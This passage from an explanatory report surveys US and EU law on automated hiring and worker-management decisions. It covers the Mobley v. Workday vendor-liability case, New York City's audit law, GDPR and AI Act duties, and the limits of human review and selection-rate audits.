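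The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind judges. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a reply by former leaders of the agency, who say the opinion relies on a solo concurrence in the New Haven firefighters' case. They also say the opinion ignores how the majority in that case reconciled the two parts of the law. The second criticism is stronger, because courts have to follow the majority.

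Law360 reported that the EEOC's plan to withdraw its part of the 1978 Guidelines had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. On that timetable, the Guidelines formally remain in place in December 2026. The EEOC's withdrawal would not change how other agencies apply them, but OPM has already removed them from its federal hiring rules. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection methods.

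Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove a method of proof but leave the duty in place. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates, because workers can still sue. But workers need data to prove a disparity, and the EEOC has also voted to stop collecting yearly reports on the make-up of large employers' workforces. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* notes that the change is still only a proposed rule.

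### Whether a software vendor is liable

An applicant who suspects a screening tool is unfair often doesn't know which employer configured it or how. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday instead of the employers. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and got none of them. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He also says that some employers required personality tests on which people with depression are likely to do worse.

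Workday argued that discrimination law does not cover a software supplier. Judge Rita Lin disagreed, because Title VII and the laws on age and disability discrimination count an employer's agents as employers. An agent can therefore be liable when a firm hands it a traditional employer's task, such as rejecting applicants. On this reasoning, a spreadsheet that applies an employer's own filter is only a tool, while software that recommends some candidates and rejects others takes part in the decision. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

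In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants. Her order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* describes the proposed group as everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through the platform since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the test for this step a "low bar". Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* adds that Workday can ask the court to reconsider once both sides have exchanged evidence. Workday's best argument may be that employers used its tools so differently that the applicants don't share one complaint. At pymetrics, most positions showed no adverse impact but some showed a lot, which suggests how that could happen.

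Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. A ruling in June allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this could expose vendors in California to claims from applicants who live elsewhere. The same ruling let one plaintiff argue that the software picked up proxies for illness, such as periods of medical leave, but threw out another plaintiff's late claim of bias against Asian Americans.

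No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. These rulings all concern whether the plaintiffs may try to prove it. But they mean that a vendor that sells one screening model to 100 employers could face a single claim covering all of them, which gives it a reason to test the model for each job before selling it.

### A promotion interview at Intuit

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit, which makes tax software. She had applied for promotion to a manager's job and had to take an automated video interview from the vendor HireVue. According to the ACLU, Intuit refused her request for human captioning, then rejected her with advice to practise "active listening".

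HireVue said the complaint had no merit and that Intuit had not used an AI assessment in this interview. Intuit also denied the allegations. If HireVue is right, the complaint is more about captions than algorithms, but the legal duty to accommodate a disability applies either way. A candidate can find out little alone, and this one could not tell whether software or a person had judged her answers.

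### City and state rules

Several US cities and states have written rules for automated decisions about workers. The table lists the main ones as of December 2026.

| Rule | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Yearly independent audit of selection rates by race and sex, a published summary, and notice to candidates |
| California, civil rights rules | October 2025 | Discrimination law applies to automated decisions; employers keep the records for four years |
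| Illinois, human rights law | January 2026 | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal; notice to workers |
| California, privacy rules | January 2027 | Notice before use, an explanation on request, and in some cases a right to opt out |
| Colorado, automated decisions law | January 2027 | Notice, reasons after an adverse decision, correction of data and human review |

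New York City's law is the oldest, and employers have largely ignored it or decided that it does not apply to them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off score would find it hard to deny that its tool is covered, but one whose recruiters glance at each file can claim that the recruiters made the decision.

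The law also gives some employers a reason not to comply. It sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the figure, but publishing it exposes the employer to lawsuits. Enforcement has been too weak to offset this. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

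California's civil rights rules cover any computational process, including a plain formula, that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, regardless of how much it contributes. They don't require an audit, but a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well it did so and what it did about the results. This gives employers more reason to test usefully than New York's fixed calculation does. Illinois doesn't require an audit either. It specifically forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, but only the general ban covers other proxies.

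In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law that would have required employers to assess the risk of discrimination and take reasonable care to avoid it. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with the narrower law in the table. The new law drops most of the duty to prevent bias and keeps the parts closest to procedural fairness. A rejected applicant will be able to get reasons and correct a wrong date of employment, but she may struggle to find out that the model gives lower scores to everyone like her.

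### Automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An employer may make such decisions only in limited cases, for example if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents. The employer must then usually let the person give their side, contest the result and have a human review it. The regulation applies to simple formulas as well as AI.

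The word "alone" could let a firm avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every score, but the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning should apply to a hiring vendor whose clients reject nearly everyone with a low score, though the court has not ruled on such a case.

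A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract of about €10 a month because of a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how they had affected the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not satisfy this duty, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she can see. This rule would have made it harder for SAS to refuse the Houston teachers.

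Drivers for Uber and a rival, Ola, have tested these rights in court. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged suspected fraud. It said that trained staff had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted this. The city's Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023 because Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or did, and the court considered their part little more than symbolic. In a parallel case, the same court ordered Ola to explain the scores it had calculated for drivers, including an estimate of how likely each was to commit fraud. The court ruled that the companies' trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. Uber was later ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully.

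The drivers needed years of litigation to get this far. The Platform Work Directive is meant to make this easier by giving people who work through apps these rights whether or not they count as employees. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. It also can't process data about workers' emotional state. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so in practice a driver's rights depend on whether their country has done it.

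The EU's AI Act will add duties for ordinary employers. AI counts as high-risk under the Act if it helps employers evaluate workers or decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. Employers that use such AI will have to tell workers about it, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Workers will be able to ask what part the AI played in a decision that seriously affects them. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

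Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. The voice-based sentiment scores that Pannini and Benassi found in British call centres would therefore be illegal in the EU. But the Act does not cover formulas in which people wrote all the rules, so a firm that ranks staff by a fixed 60/40 composite has duties under the GDPR but not under the Act.

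### Whether a human reviewer is a safeguard

Most of these laws rely on a human being somewhere in the process, but that does not always reassure workers. In another of Newman and colleagues' experiments, participants judged how a company set bonuses. They thought the process was less fair when the human resources team could adjust an algorithm's figure by up to 10% than when people ran it. They were happier when the team decided first and could consult the algorithm.

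The participants had a point, because a reviewer who sees only the score has no basis for disagreeing with it, and one who must check 400 rejections in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. California's privacy rules are meant to exclude this sort of review. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

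A reviewer can overturn a model's decisions without being good at catching its mistakes. Suppose a model rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer who overturned 5% of the rejections at random would reinstate, on average, five people who were wrongly rejected and 45 who were rightly rejected. An employer that reported these 50 reversals would look conscientious. It could test the reviewer by slipping in files with known errors, such as a missing degree, and counting how many the reviewer spots.

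A reviewer with real freedom may instead make decisions worse. Managers who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires, and in the experiment that UNSW Business School describes, managers tended to set aside low ratings to protect a relationship. A firm can limit this risk by separating appeals about facts from appeals about judgement. If the packer who prays for half an hour shows that the formula counted those minutes as work, the reviewer should correct the hours and run the same formula again. The reviewer doesn't have to judge how good a packer he is, and the firm can make the same correction for everyone else.

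Appeals about judgement are harder, because a reviewer has to decide whether the formula left out something important. The reviewer should write down what the formula left out before seeing how counting it would change the result, for the same reason that a firm should fix its weights in advance. The firm can then check whether it grants such exceptions equally often to men and women.

### What an audit of selection rates leaves untested

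An appeal helps someone who suspects an error, while an audit can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see. But an audit like New York's covers only selection rates, and its method can make a tool look better than it is. If a tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, the ratio between groups' selection rates will usually be lower than the audit reports, because a gap in average scores affects the ratio more at a high cut-off.

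Bommasani and colleagues analysed whether pymetrics recommended each applicant, but some employers instead saw a separate "highly recommended" group or scores divided into five tiers. An employer that interviewed only the top tier used a much stricter cut-off than the one in the analysis.

Combining different jobs causes a similar problem. In the same data, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. New York's rules sometimes let an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' data, so a software firm could publish reassuring figures based largely on hiring by shops.

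The New York audit also examines only race and sex, so it would not have covered Mobley's claims about age and depression. Adding disability would not be simple. Disabilities vary so much that a tool could treat most disabled people well and still work badly for everyone who is Deaf. An employer may have only two or three Deaf applicants in a year, so checking whether they can take the test at all would be more useful than calculating their selection rate.

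A yearly audit covers only the version of the tool that the auditor tested. If the vendor updates its tool as often as Talenteria does, applicants may face a dozen unaudited versions before the next audit.

New York's law has also never required the audit to check whether the score predicts performance. This check, called validation, is the part of the 1978 Guidelines that employers find most burdensome. If the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines, an employer could meet every remaining audit duty with a test that no one has ever validated.
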